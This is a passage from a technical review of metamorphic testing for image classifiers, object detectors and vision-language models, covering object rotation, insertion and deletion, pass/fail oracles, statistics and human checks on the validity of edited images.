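| Which picture shows the object after a stated turn? | 25 | 29.8 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

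The high scores in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem. When the object had not rotated, the two pictures were copies of the same photograph, so a model could succeed by detecting any difference between them, without recognizing it as a rotation.

When the models had to name the angle, many of them usually answered 0°, 90° or 180°, although these were right in only a third of cases. Three open models gave one of these angles in 92–99.6% of their answers, GPT-4o in 82% and GPT-5.4 in 69%. The open models did the same without pictures, so the tendency comes largely from text. Rounding doesn't explain it, because a model that rounded would answer 0° for a turn of 30°, and these models mostly answered 90°.

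Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a small decoder to read the rough size of the rotation from a model's internal signals, then gave the result back to the model as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on small, medium and large rotations from 41% to 67%, which suggests that the model's internal signals contain more information about the rotation than it uses in its answer.

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and most of the other models are older, so current ones may do better. For now, testers shouldn't use a model's estimate of an object's angle to judge whether it recognised the object. It would also be unfair to require exact angles for a pass, since people got them right only slightly more than half the time.

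### When rotation changes the right answer

Rotating some objects changes their meaning. A 6 becomes a 9 after a half turn, and an arrow pointing ahead points right after a clockwise quarter turn. In much of Europe, a triangular sign warns of a hazard when its point is at the top and means "give way" when its point is at the bottom. If a tester rotates such an object but still expects the original label, a model that reads it correctly will appear to fail.

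When text is rotated by a half turn, a rule gives the new correct answer. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reverse the order of the characters and replace each with the character it looks like upside down, so "68" becomes "89". They leave out characters that don't look like any character upside down. They made 342 pairs of text images this way and tested nine vision-language models. Six of the models read more than 94% of the rotated strings correctly when they saw them, which supports using the rule's output as the expected answer. But when the models saw only the original and had to predict how it would read after a half turn, the best model was right 6% of the time. Asking a model to predict the effect of a rotation is therefore not a reliable way to get the expected answer.

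Pictures have no such rule. The same researchers collected 68 images from the web that show one thing upright and another upside down. Two people checked every image, and the team discarded those without a stable second reading. Even when given the turned picture, the models named its content correctly only 41–59% of the time. Such images are unlikely to appear by chance in street photographs, but logos, posters and drawings on vehicles can cause the same problem.

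More often, rotating an object doesn't change what it is but changes what is happening in the scene. An overturned car is still a car, but "a parked car" is no longer a good caption, and a driving model should not plan the same route past it. The table shows which answers should change for the car viewed from behind.

| Question | Flat quarter turn | Half turn about the vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
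| What is the object? | Same | Same |
| How many cars are there? | Same | Same |
| What colour is it? | Same | Same |
| Is it upright? | Changes | Same |
| Is it facing the camera? | Same | Changes |
| Are its tail lights visible? | Same | Changes |
| Has there been an accident? | Probably changes | Same, unless it now faces the traffic |

Rotating a car within the image plane can't turn it around while keeping it upright. If the car is seen from behind, a 90-degree rotation puts it on its side, but it still points away from the camera. If it is seen from the side and faces left, a 180-degree rotation makes it face right but also puts it on its roof. A tester therefore needs 3D rotation to show a car facing the wrong way in its lane, which is one of the rarer and more dangerous street scenes.

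### Choosing classes and angles

A tester can use a class at a given angle if it meets four conditions:

1. People who see only the turned object still give it the same name.
2. The object could rest in that position, on that spot.
3. The turn makes a visible difference.
4. The question doesn't depend on text, an arrow or a symbol on the object, unless the tester has worked out the new answer in advance.

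The first condition removes accidental views and signs that become different signs when rotated. The third removes objects such as balls and plain vases, which look almost the same when rotated, so a model would pass without being tested on an unusual pose. OR-Bench began with 100 products, and Wang, Cai and colleagues dropped 27 because their symmetry made the orientation unclear.

The second condition is the strictest for flat rotation. A car seen from behind can lie on either side or on its roof, so rotations of 90°, 180° and 270° are possible. Small tilts are also possible, since a 12-centimetre kerb under the wheels on one side tilts a car by about 5° if its wheels are 1.5 metres apart. A car tilted by 45° would need a ditch or another vehicle to lean on. A standing person can be rotated to lie down, but not to balance on their head. A motorcycle seen from the front or back can be rotated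 onto either side, but rotating one seen from the side would leave it standing on its rear wheel. DistroFair's random angles often break this condition.

Traffic lights are a poor choice of object to rotate. A traffic light is attached to a pole, so rotating the light alone disconnects it from the pole, and a half turn puts the red lamp at the bottom.

For the remaining cases, the tester can start with the small tilts, then move to the resting positions, asking the model each time what the object is and whether it is upright. A model that answers "car" and "upright" for a car on its roof has recognised the object but missed the rotation. Comparing only object lists would count this as a pass.

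## Deciding whether the model failed

After an edit, the tester has the model's answers for the original and edited images and needs a rule for deciding whether the model passed or failed. If the tester has a list of what the photograph actually contains, they can measure errors directly. Otherwise, they can compare the two answers, or choose an edit that requires a different answer and check whether the model gives one.

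### With labels

If somebody has counted the objects in the seed image, the tester can check whether the edit moved the model's answer closer to the truth or further from it. Let G(c) be the true number of unedited objects of class c, and let S(c) and M(c) again be the numbers that the model reports before and after the edit. Rajan and colleagues define the error as

Err(c) = |M(c) − G(c)| − |S(c) − G(c)|.

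The photograph with two added cats contains 15 cars. Microsoft's service found 3 before the edit and 2 after it, so the error is |2 − 15| − |3 − 15| = 13 − 12 = 1. An error of 0 means the count is as far from the truth as before, and a negative error means it is closer.

This formula measures only the effect of the edit. The 12 cars that Microsoft's service had already missed don't count, and a model that never reports any cars scores 0 on every image. A tester who has labels should therefore report ordinary accuracy as well.

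Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. DistroFair adds up the scores for a class over all the mutated images and divides by the total number of objects of that class. If a service stops detecting a car in one image and detects an extra real car in another, the total is 0, although both answers changed.

### Without labels

The metamorphic oracle uses the model's first answer as the reference. If M(c) is less than S(c), the difference is the number of exclusion errors. If M(c) is greater, the difference is the number of inclusion errors. This saves labelling work and avoids requiring every model to detect the same objects. Rajan and colleagues give the example of a speed camera that only needs to detect number plates.

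The table applies both oracles to three of their examples: inserting the cats, deleting the people from the second street and rotating a person in the third.

| Service and class | Reference count | Before | After | Label oracle | Metamorphic oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, car | 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Exclusion error |
| Amazon, traffic light | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Inclusion error |
| Amazon, bus | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Inclusion error |
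| Google, car | 12 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Inclusion error |
| Google, traffic light | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Exclusion error |
| Google, building | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Inclusion error |

In three of the six rows, the "inclusion error" is a real object that the service had missed the first time. The second answer is better in these cases, but the change still reveals a weakness, because the traffic light was just as visible before the edit removed the people. Exclusion errors are stronger evidence that the edit made the answer worse, although they can also be corrections if the first answer included an object that wasn't there.

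Both oracles compare only counts, so neither detects a change when a model loses one car and finds another. Overlapping class names inflate the error count. Microsoft's service lists taxis separately from cars, so if an edit changes one label from "car" to "taxi", the test records both an exclusion error and an inclusion error for a single vehicle. Testers should decide which names to merge before running tests.

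### Comparing boxes instead of counts

A detector also gives the position of each object, which allows the tester to match objects individually. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. If a box of width w moves sideways by a distance d without changing size, then

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

In MetaOD, Wang counts two boxes with the same label as a match if their IoU exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. At that threshold, a box can move sideways by just under a third of its width and still match. For a car 90 pixels wide, a shift of 20 pixels gives an IoU of 70/110 = 0.64 and passes, while a shift of 40 pixels gives 50/130 = 0.38 and fails.

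MetaOD then treats the boxes from the seed image as correct and computes the mean average precision (mAP) of the boxes from the mutated image, leaving out the inserted object. For each class, it goes through the new boxes from most to least confident, computing the *precision* (the share of boxes so far that match an original one) and the *recall* (the share of original boxes found so far) at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its average over the classes. A test passes only if mAP is 100%.

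Suppose the detector found three cars in the seed image. If it finds only two of them in the mutated image, recall is two thirds, average precision is 67% and the test fails. If it finds all three, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but also reports a non-existent car with a confidence of 0.85, average precision falls to about 83% and the test also fails.

However, a non-existent car detected with confidence 0.6 would pass. When the program reaches it, recall is already 100% with perfect precision, so nothing further down the list can reduce the area. MetaOD's 100% requirement therefore doesn't catch every false detection, and a tester should also count the boxes that match no real object.

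Gao and colleagues use average precision too, because they consider exact equality between the two outputs too strict. They also count two kinds of individual error that a single score would merge. The system has missed an object if no new box overlaps it, and has found the object but misplaced the box if they overlap with an IoU of 0.5 or less. Missing an object is usually more serious, because a driving system may still brake for a misplaced box.

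Systems that label every pixel also need a tolerance. Woodlief and colleagues allowed a drop of one percentage point, which could hide a missed pedestrian. A tester should therefore set the tolerance below the share of the image that the smallest important object occupies.

### What happens to the edited object

Rajan and colleagues expect extra errors in the edited class, so they keep them out of the score by setting the expected count for that class to zero. If DistroFair adds a fourth car to a street, it therefore also ignores the three original cars, and the model could miss all of them without penalty. Cars are among the most common objects in street scenes, so this is a considerable gap in the test.

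Wang removes only the detection of the inserted object, so MetaOD still checks the original cars. Gao and colleagues also require the system to find the inserted car. They can check this because they placed the car and know its exact bounding box.

The simplest solution is to keep two scores, one for the edited object and one for everything else. Missing a newly inserted pedestrian is a different failure from missing a traffic light because a pedestrian has appeared. A single combined score would not separate these failures, and a score that excludes the pedestrian would not count the first.

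### When the answer has to change

Under all the rules so far, a model fails when it changes its answer about something that stayed the same. A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the object is gone. *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tests for this with two edits. An *object-corrupting* mutation covers the object with a plain colour and leaves the background, while an *object-preserving* mutation covers the background and leaves the object.

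Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a computer mouse on a desk. After the object-preserving edit, it must still label the image "mouse". After the object-corrupting edit, it must either give another label or become less certain. For a classifier that gives one label per image, certainty is the gap between the probabilities of its top two labels.

If "mouse" has a probability of 0.80 and "keyboard" 0.15, the certainty is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. If covering the mouse changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, the certainty falls to 0.30 and the model passes, even though its answer is still "mouse". It fails only if it keeps the label and its certainty stays the same or rises.

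Tian and colleagues applied this to 18 single-label classifiers and three multi-label ones, using only photographs that each model had classified correctly. They made every edit in black, grey and white, and counted a failure if the model failed on at least two of the three versions. They also checked samples of four models' failures by hand.

| | Object covered (%) | Background covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
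| Correct answers that failed, single-label models | 0.6–2.0 | 8.8–18.8 |
| Correct answers that failed, multi-label models | 4.7–5.5 | 24.4–34.9 |
| Checked failures confirmed, single-label models | 64.1 | 96.4 |
| Checked failures confirmed, multi-label model | 78.2 | 86.5 |

The low rates in the first column partly reflect the lenient rule, under which a model passes if its certainty falls at all. NASNetLarge, the single-label model with the highest accuracy on ordinary photographs, failed on 2.0% of its correct answers when the object was covered, compared with 0.6% for MobileNet, the least accurate. When the background was covered instead, NASNetLarge failed less often than MobileNet (8.8% compared with 18.8%). A plausible explanation is that better classifiers have learned more from both the object and its surroundings.

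Most of the unconfirmed failures in the first column came from incomplete labels. In 181 of the 235 unconfirmed cases among the single-label models, the photograph contained another copy of the object that nobody had outlined. In one, the edit covered one sweet in a display and left many others, so "confectionery" was still a good answer. Missing outlines matter less when the edit covers the background, because one visible copy of the object is enough to justify the label.

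The confirmation rates also show only that the edit worked as intended, not that the model relied on the background. In the multi-label tests, the edit covered each object's exact outline, which left a silhouette. A black patch shaped like an aeroplane in the sky is fairly good evidence of an aeroplane, so the model may have used the shape rather than the background.

The choice of colour also affected the results. Tian and colleagues repeated the test on one model with 15 colours and concluded that three were enough. But of the 232 photographs that failed with three colours when the object was covered, only 169 also failed with 15. About a quarter of the failures depended on which colours they used.

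They rejected inpainting because the tool they tried left parts of objects behind and took about 15 seconds per image. Current removal models do much better, so testers can now use a stricter rule. After every object in a class has been cleanly deleted, the model fails if it still reports that class, even if it has become less certain. BEAF applies this rule to yes-or-no questions, which is why it exposed such high error rates.

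### Answers in words

Vision-language models are harder to assess because two differently worded answers can both be right. In VLTest, Duan and colleagues treat a changed answer only as a candidate failure, which a second vision-language model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checks in two separate steps. The first step checks whether the correct answer is still the same after the edit. The new answer is supplied only in the second step, which checks whether it is wrong.

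The 148,314 candidate failures were edited versions of inputs that the models under test had answered correctly. The edits changed the images, the accompanying texts or both. Image edits changed colours and textures across the picture instead of deleting or moving chosen objects. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidates as failures. In 14.8%, the edit had changed the correct answer, and in 1.4% the model's new answer was right but phrased differently. In the rest, the edited input made no sense or the judge did not reach a decision. For edits to the image alone, the judge confirmed 86–92%.

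People agreed with 89–95% of the confirmed failures that they checked, depending on the task. A judge of this kind is therefore useful but makes mistakes, which may be more common for object edits. If vision-language models often fail to detect a missing spout, a judge built on one will sometimes fail too. The tester already knows what the edit removed or added, and can usually work out the expected answer without a judge. It is safer to use the judge only to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the expected one, for example whether "nobody" means the same as "no people".

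### DistroFair's test of three image services

In 2023, Rajan and colleagues ran the largest published test to combine all three edits in this way, using the image services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They obtained 56,544 test images from 300 MS-COCO and 315 Cityscapes photographs, counting each image once for every service that received it. They ran deletions once, because the result is always the same, and insertions and rotations five times with different random choices.

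The label oracle found errors in 20.9% of the images. The table gives the share for each service, with the two sets of photographs combined. The first four columns use the label oracle and the last two use the metamorphic oracle over all the edits.

| Service | Insertion (%) | Deletion (%) | Rotation (%) | All edits (%) | Exclusion errors (%) | Inclusion errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
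| Microsoft | 41.4 | 36.5 | 32.0 | 39.2 | 15.2 | 27.7 |
| Google | 11.1 | 27.6 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 17.3 | 11.0 |
| Amazon | 7.3 | 32.6 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 25.9 |
| All three | 21.0 | 32.2 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 15.2 | 21.4 |

The ranking of the services depends on the oracle. Microsoft's service has the highest error rate by the label oracle and for inclusion errors, but Google's has the highest for exclusion errors. Amazon's error rate is much lower than Microsoft's by the label oracle but only slightly lower for inclusion errors. The overall figures mainly reflect insertions, which account for 73% of the images.

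An image counts toward these percentages only if it contains an error in a class whose error rate is above the service's average, so they are not the share of images on which a service made a mistake. A small difference in the error rate of a common class such as "car" can therefore determine whether all its errors count or none do. This may explain one odd result for Google's service. After insertions into the Cityscapes photographs, 28% of the images had a counted exclusion error, but only 4% had a counted error by the label oracle.

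Accuracy is easier to interpret. On the edited MS-COCO images that exposed errors, the services' average accuracy on unedited classes was 0.46, compared with 0.49 on the original photographs. On Cityscapes it fell from 0.43 to 0.32. Amazon's accuracy on MS-COCO rose slightly, from 0.649 to 0.658, even though these images were selected for containing errors. A service can evidently miss one object in an edited image and still detect others.

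### The reference labels

The two oracles identified mostly the same classes as having above-average error rates. The label oracle identified 76 classes, and the metamorphic oracle identified 69 of those plus 27 others, for a combined total of 103. Rajan and colleagues conclude that the metamorphic oracle is a good substitute when there are no labels.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reference labels include the answers of the services under test. The services can report thousands of classes, while the Cityscapes labels cover only 30. To fill the gaps, Rajan and colleagues merged the dataset's labels with everything that the three services reported for the seed image. If this merger keeps the highest count from any source, as the union of such lists normally does, then G(c) can never be lower than S(c). When M(c) is no higher than G(c) either, the formula simplifies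 to

Err(c) = (G(c) − M(c)) − (G(c) − S(c)) = S(c) − M(c).

The true number of objects is no longer part of the comparison, so both oracles treat every exclusion error the same way, whether or not the lost object was real. Some of their agreement therefore follows from the method. Agreement with labels made entirely by people would be better evidence.

The merged labels can also penalize a correct answer. Suppose a photograph contains one bus but Amazon's service reports two, so the reference count becomes two. If the service reports one bus after the edit, its count is now correct, but its score is |1 − 2| − |2 − 2| = 1, which counts as an error.

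### Comparison with unedited photographs

To find out whether the edits were worth making, Rajan and colleagues also looked for classes with below-average accuracy in the original photographs. They found 79, compared with 103 for DistroFair. The two lists shared 52 classes, so 51 appeared only after editing and 27 only in the originals.

However, the 103 classes from the edited images come from two oracles, and the 79 from the originals come from one. With the label oracle alone, the edited images gave 76 classes. The 51 additional classes are also hard to interpret without a control, because a second set of unedited photographs would probably have produced a somewhat different list from the first. Some classes are close to the average, so they could appear on one list and not the other.

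The edits were at least quick to make. DistroFair produced 18,186 images in about 39 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, or one every 7.7 seconds. Its test of Amazon's service on MS-COCO took about 15 hours and counted errors in 847 images, or roughly one a minute, if an image with both an inclusion and an exclusion error counts twice.

### When a class has an unusually high error rate

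Rajan and colleagues define a fair model as one that recognises every class with approximately the same probability. But in practice, DistroFair reports a class as unfairly treated if its error rate is above the mean for all classes. If a model has only two classes, with error rates of 0.30 and 0.31, DistroFair reports the second because it is above the mean of 0.305, even though the two rates are approximately equal.

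Unless every class has exactly the same failure rate, at least one class must be above the mean, so DistroFair will find unfairness in practically every model. But a model that fails on 90% of the objects in every class would pass.

This makes it hard to interpret the finding that 32% of the classes had unfair error rates under the label oracle. When most classes have low error rates and a few have high ones, about a third of the classes will often be above the mean. For example, if the rates follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of skewed data, 37% are above the mean regardless of how much the classes differ.

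Small samples make the problem worse. The main analysis left out classes that occurred fewer than ten times, but even with ten objects, if a model fails on three, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 11% to 60%. DistroFair's repeated edits don't help much, since they test the same ten objects again.

A better rule would set a minimum difference in error rate in advance, such as five percentage points, and report a class only if the entire confidence interval for the difference between its error rate and that of the other classes is above that minimum. The tester should also compare objects of similar size. Traffic lights are much smaller than cars in most street photographs, so a higher error rate for traffic lights may be mostly due to their size.

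### Random variation

A commercial service or a vision-language model may answer differently when it receives the same image twice. If this happens for 3% of images, a test with 1,000 mutated images would record about 30 changed answers even when the edits had no effect. The tester should first measure this rate by sending each seed image several times.

When Duan and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they sent each model both the seed and the edited input five more times. They accepted a failure only if at least three of the five new answers to the seed were right and at least three of the five to the edited input were wrong. The models' answers varied for 2.3% to 4.7% of the seeds, depending on the model and task. These figures are rough because each comes from only one or two seeds out of about 40, and newer models may vary more or less.

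A majority vote removes most random failures but not all. If a model gives a wrong answer 20% of the time at random, it will be wrong in at least three of five queries about 6% of the time. Repeating queries is usually affordable. In 2019, Amazon charged Wang $21.50 for 38,939 images, and at that price five repeats of 1,000 images would cost less than $3. While checking failures by hand, Wang also resubmitted about 800 of the images that had caused them.

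A fixed confidence threshold can turn a tiny change in confidence into an error. If a detector reports only objects with a confidence of at least 0.5, a car that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 disappears from the output. The tester should choose the threshold before seeing the results and use the same one for both images. Duan and colleagues similarly set the thresholds for their filters, which discard unsuitable edits, on a pilot sample that they left out of the evaluation. If the model provides confidence scores, the tester should record them too, so that a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 doesn't look the same as one from 0.95 to 0.10.

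### Paired statistics

Suppose a tester adds a dog to each of 200 street photographs and asks the model, before and after the change, whether there is a traffic light. Each mutated image has its own seed image, and the statistics should use that pairing. McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, does this for answers that are either right or wrong.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
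| Right before | 150 | 24 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 16 |

The 166 photographs in which the model was right both times or wrong both times reveal nothing about the effect of the dog. Only the other 34 matter. If the dog had no effect, the model should be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. With b = 24 changes for the worse and c = 10 for the better, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 14² / 34 = 5.8.

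A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so it is reasonable evidence that the dog does harm. When b + c is below about 25, the tester should use the exact binomial version of the test.

The test detects only a difference between b and c. If a model lost 50 traffic lights and found 50 others, the statistic would be zero, although half the model's answers had changed. The tester should therefore also compare the total number of changes, b + c, with the number that occur when the model receives the same image twice.

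McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which is false when several mutated images come from one photograph. DistroFair could make up to 35 insertions from a single seed image, all with the same street in the background. The tester can account for this with a *cluster bootstrap*, which means drawing seed photographs at random with replacement, taking all the mutated images made from each, and recalculating the error rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate would vary with a different choice of photographs. Duan and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.

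Rajan and colleagues compared the error rates of original and mutated images with a Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two groups as unrelated. The test gave a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ that chance alone would produce a difference this large. That figure is much too low, because the test treats thousands of images from 615 photographs as independent. It also doesn't measure the size of the difference, which a tester needs to decide whether the difference matters.

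## Checking that a mutated image keeps its meaning

Every rule for deciding whether a model failed assumes that the tester knows what the mutated image shows. If the edit went wrong, a correct answer can count as a failure, or a wrong answer as a pass. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, divide the problem into checks for *alignment* (the image contains the intended edit), *faithfulness* (everything else has stayed the same) and *validity* (the picture as a whole is plausible).

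Suppose a tester asks an image editor to turn a car to face the camera, but the car's direction doesn't change. This edit fails on alignment. The model under test correctly lists the same objects as before, and the tester wrongly concludes that it can handle turned cars. *DiTailed* (2026) reports that general-purpose editors also sometimes make an object face right when the instruction was left.

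*DLEBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing small objects, includes an example of an unfaithful edit. The instruction was to change a blue dustpan to red. The edited picture had a red object in the right place, but it was larger than the original dustpan, and the broom beside it had disappeared. A vision model that correctly stopped reporting the broom would appear to have made an exclusion error.

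To illustrate validity, Wang, Yuan and colleagues describe a portrait in which an editor built on GPT-4V closed the person's eyes. The rest of the face stayed the same, but the closed eyes had a sharp edge around them.

Validity can mean that a person can still label the image or that the image is realistic, and these are better checked individually. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels, and they treat realism as a separate matter. A dog with a hard edge around it looks unrealistic but is still clearly a dog. A smoothly painted car hanging above a road may look like a photograph, but the scene is impossible.

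### How well editors follow instructions

Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested four image-editing tools that take written instructions. Three of them combined a vision-language model (GPT-4V, LLaVA or CogVLM) with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The vision-language model described how the edited picture should look, and Stable Diffusion drew it from the description and the original. The fourth, InstructPix2Pix, was a version of Stable Diffusion trained on pairs of images with instructions. Doctoral students scored the edits of 50 seed images per instruction from 0 (failed) to 5. The table gives the average scores for two of the tools.

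| Instruction | GPT-4V: alignment | GPT-4V: faithfulness | GPT-4V: validity | InstructPix2Pix: alignment | InstructPix2Pix: faithfulness | InstructPix2Pix: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the image by 180° | 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Change the background to a library | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Dress the dog | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Give the dog bionic legs | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
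| Put glasses on the dog | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

None of the four editors scored above 0.1 for alignment on rotation, while the ordinary formula for rotating an image scored 4.9. GPT-4V's other two scores for rotation are high because its images were mostly close to the unrotated original. Similarly, InstructPix2Pix hardly ever added snow to driving scenes when instructed to, but it still averaged 3.3 out of 5 because it scored 0.1 for alignment, 5.0 for faithfulness and 4.9 for validity. An image should therefore have to pass each check separately.

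The last four instructions are *semantic replacements*, which replace part of the picture with something new. Wang, Yuan and colleagues conclude that the editors do these impressively well, but the scores only partly support this. They count a score above 2 as satisfactory, and only 7 of the 16 alignment scores for semantic replacement are above 2, including four for the glasses.

Newer editors can turn an object in space, though not reliably. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialEdit*, asked several to show an object from one of eight standard views, such as front-left. A vision-language model judged whether the view was correct (v) and whether the object and background were otherwise unchanged (c), both from 0 to 1. The score was

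√(v × c),

so an editor that returned the wrong view would get 0 however well it preserved the picture. Google's Nano Banana scored 0.42, Seedream 4 scored 0.48 and QwenImageEdit 0.53. An editor that the researchers had trained on such rotations scored 0.63. All four scored between 7.5 and 7.7 out of 10 on a benchmark of general editing, so general skill is a poor guide to rotation.

Other angles are harder. The table shows how often a judging model accepted the new view in tests from *Seeing vs. Knowing* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026).

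| Editor | Eight standard views (%) | Arbitrary angles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 69.7 | 6.0 |
| SpatialEdit | 88.9 | 19.0 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Thinking in Boxes | 51.4 | 46.0 |
| Zhang and Zhang's editor | 86.7 | 58.0 |

Zhang and Zhang's editor reconstructs the object as a 3D model and renders it in the new pose to guide the edit, but it still got 42% of the arbitrary angles wrong. The arbitrary-angle tests used synthetic scenes, so the angle may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The choice of judge also matters. SpatialEdit's combined score on the standard views was 0.63 in Xiao and colleagues' test but 0.83 in Zhang and Zhang's, which used a different judging model.

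A tester who needs only flat rotation can avoid these editors by using a formula to rotate the cut-out by the exact angle. For 3D rotation, someone should check which way every object faces.

### Ratings of DistroFair's images

Rajan and colleagues asked people to rate 30 of DistroFair's mutated images, ten for each type of edit, and the 30 photographs they were made from. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how realistic each image was and how likely the scene was to occur in real life. They also counted the vehicles in each image. The researchers used five unambiguous images to exclude careless respondents, which left 81 of 105 responses.

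| Average rating | Real | All mutated | Deletion | Rotation | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of the image | 7.89 | 6.35 | 7.21 | 6.57 | 5.26 |
| Likelihood of the scene | 8.11 | 6.71 | 7.48 | 6.88 | 5.78 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the realism of the mutated images at 6.35 on average and that of real images at 7.89, a difference of 1.54 points. Rajan and colleagues divide the first average by the second and conclude that the mutated images are 80% as realistic as real ones, but this ratio depends on where the scale starts. If people had given the same answers on a scale from −5 to 5, the averages would be 1.35 and 2.89, and the ratio would be 47%. On a scale from 1 to 11, it would be 83%. The difference is the same on all three scales, so it is the better figure to report.

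An average rating also doesn't show whether every image looks slightly wrong or a few look absurd, which a tester needs to know. Some of the mutated images received ratings between 1 and 3.

With 81 raters, the average rating for each image is fairly precise, but ten images are a small sample of what an operator can produce. If the average ratings of images made with the same operator have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two operators is about 1.4 points. The gap between deletion and insertion (1.95) is larger than this, but the gaps between deletion and rotation (0.64) and between rotation and insertion (1.31) are smaller.

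The operators were also applied to different photographs. The published averages imply that nine of the ten deletion images came from MS-COCO and one from Cityscapes, while the rotation images were split evenly between the two datasets.

Rajan and colleagues compared the two sets of realism ratings with a Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic gives a clearer idea of the difference than the 80% does. If all 81 people rated every image, each set had 81 × 30 = 2,430 ratings. Dividing the statistic by the number of possible pairs gives

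3,791,661.5 / 2,430² = 0.64.

A randomly chosen rating of a real photograph was higher than a randomly chosen rating of a mutated image 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If the two sets of ratings did not differ, the figure would be 50%.

An automatic score called CLIP-IQA did not detect this difference. It measures how well CLIP matches an image with two opposite phrases, in this case "Realistic photo" and "Unrealistic photo". If the strengths of the two matches are a and b, the score is

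e^a / (e^a + e^b),

which approaches 1 when the first phrase fits much better. The average was 0.695 for the real photographs and 0.696 for the mutated images, and the same calculation as above gives 448.5 / 30² = 0.498, almost exactly chance. Rajan and colleagues take this as evidence that their edits preserve image quality. It is more likely that the score is too insensitive, because people did see a difference in the same 60 images.

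Wang, Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured alignment with CLIP. When the instruction was to dress the dog, people rated InstructPix2Pix the lowest of the four editors, but its CLIP score was the highest, at 0.50 compared with 0.49 for each of the others.

### Asking for the expected answer

A mutated image can show signs of editing and still be a fair test, as long as people still give the expected answer. For MissingBench-Verified, Luo and colleagues had three annotators answer the question given to the models about each image and also rate the signs of editing from 1 (none) to 5 (obvious). The edited images averaged 2.8 and the originals 1.4, so the edits were often noticeable, but the annotators still gave the expected answer nearly every time.

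Luo and colleagues sent an item back for re-editing if annotators still reported the missing part as present, if at least two rated the signs of editing at 4 or 5, or if at least two could not see the part in the original. They sent back 21 items at least once. This rule covers alignment and obvious artefacts but not faithfulness, because the annotators never compared the two images. That is acceptable for a question about a spout, but in a street scene the tester also needs to know whether the edit changed the traffic light.

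Checking only whether an image is recognisable can be misleading. Riccio and Tonella used five programs to generate pictures of house numbers that were supposed to show a 5 but that a classifier read as another digit. People recognised 90% of the images from one program, Sinvad, as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so the classifier may well have been right about the rest. Across the five programs, an average of 38% of the recognisable images kept their original digit.

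In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) checked whether images kept their labels after a different kind of edit. Their program captions a photograph, uses a language model to change details in the caption, such as the colour of a bird, and generates a new picture that follows the outlines of the original. Five crowd workers judged each image, and the researchers kept a verdict only if at least four agreed. Of 300 randomly chosen images, 299 (99.7%) kept their label. But in a separate sample of 100 images that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified, only 82.7% were valid.

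The share of valid images is normally somewhat lower among a model's failures than in the whole test set, because models are more likely to fail on invalid images. Suppose that 2% of the test images are invalid, and that a model fails on all of these and on 5% of the valid ones. The model then fails on 6.9% of the images, and 29% of its failures are false alarms.

However, the two DILLEMA results differ by more than this explanation can account for. ResNet18 got 53.3% of the generated images wrong. If 17.3% of those were invalid, then at least 9% of all the generated images were invalid, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images instead of one. Baresi and colleagues mention two types of question, apparently one for each sample, which may explain the difference. The 17.3% figure is more relevant to a tester because it describes the images the model got wrong.

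They also checked 100 generated driving scenes. Among the scenes with a clear verdict, vehicles remained in all 24 that should have contained them, but pedestrians remained in only 11 of 13. Thirteen scenes are too few for a precise rate, but small objects such as pedestrians evidently need a separate check.

### Running a human check

A tester can combine the best parts of these studies by drawing one random sample from the images the model failed on and another from those it passed, mixing in unedited photographs, and asking people the question the model was given, with an option for "can't tell". Each person should see only one version of a scene, because someone who remembers a man on the pavement will notice that he has gone. Luo et al. and Rajan et al. showed both versions to the same people, though not side by side.

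In a second round, people see the seed image and the mutated image together, with the edited region marked, and say whether anything else has changed. This round checks faithfulness, and it has to come second because it reveals the edit.

Hidden controls help to identify careless answers. Wang, Yuan and colleagues gave each participant ten unedited copies presented as mutated images, for which the correct scores were 0 for alignment and 5 for the other two checks. They planned to exclude anyone who got more than 20% of these wrong, but nobody did.

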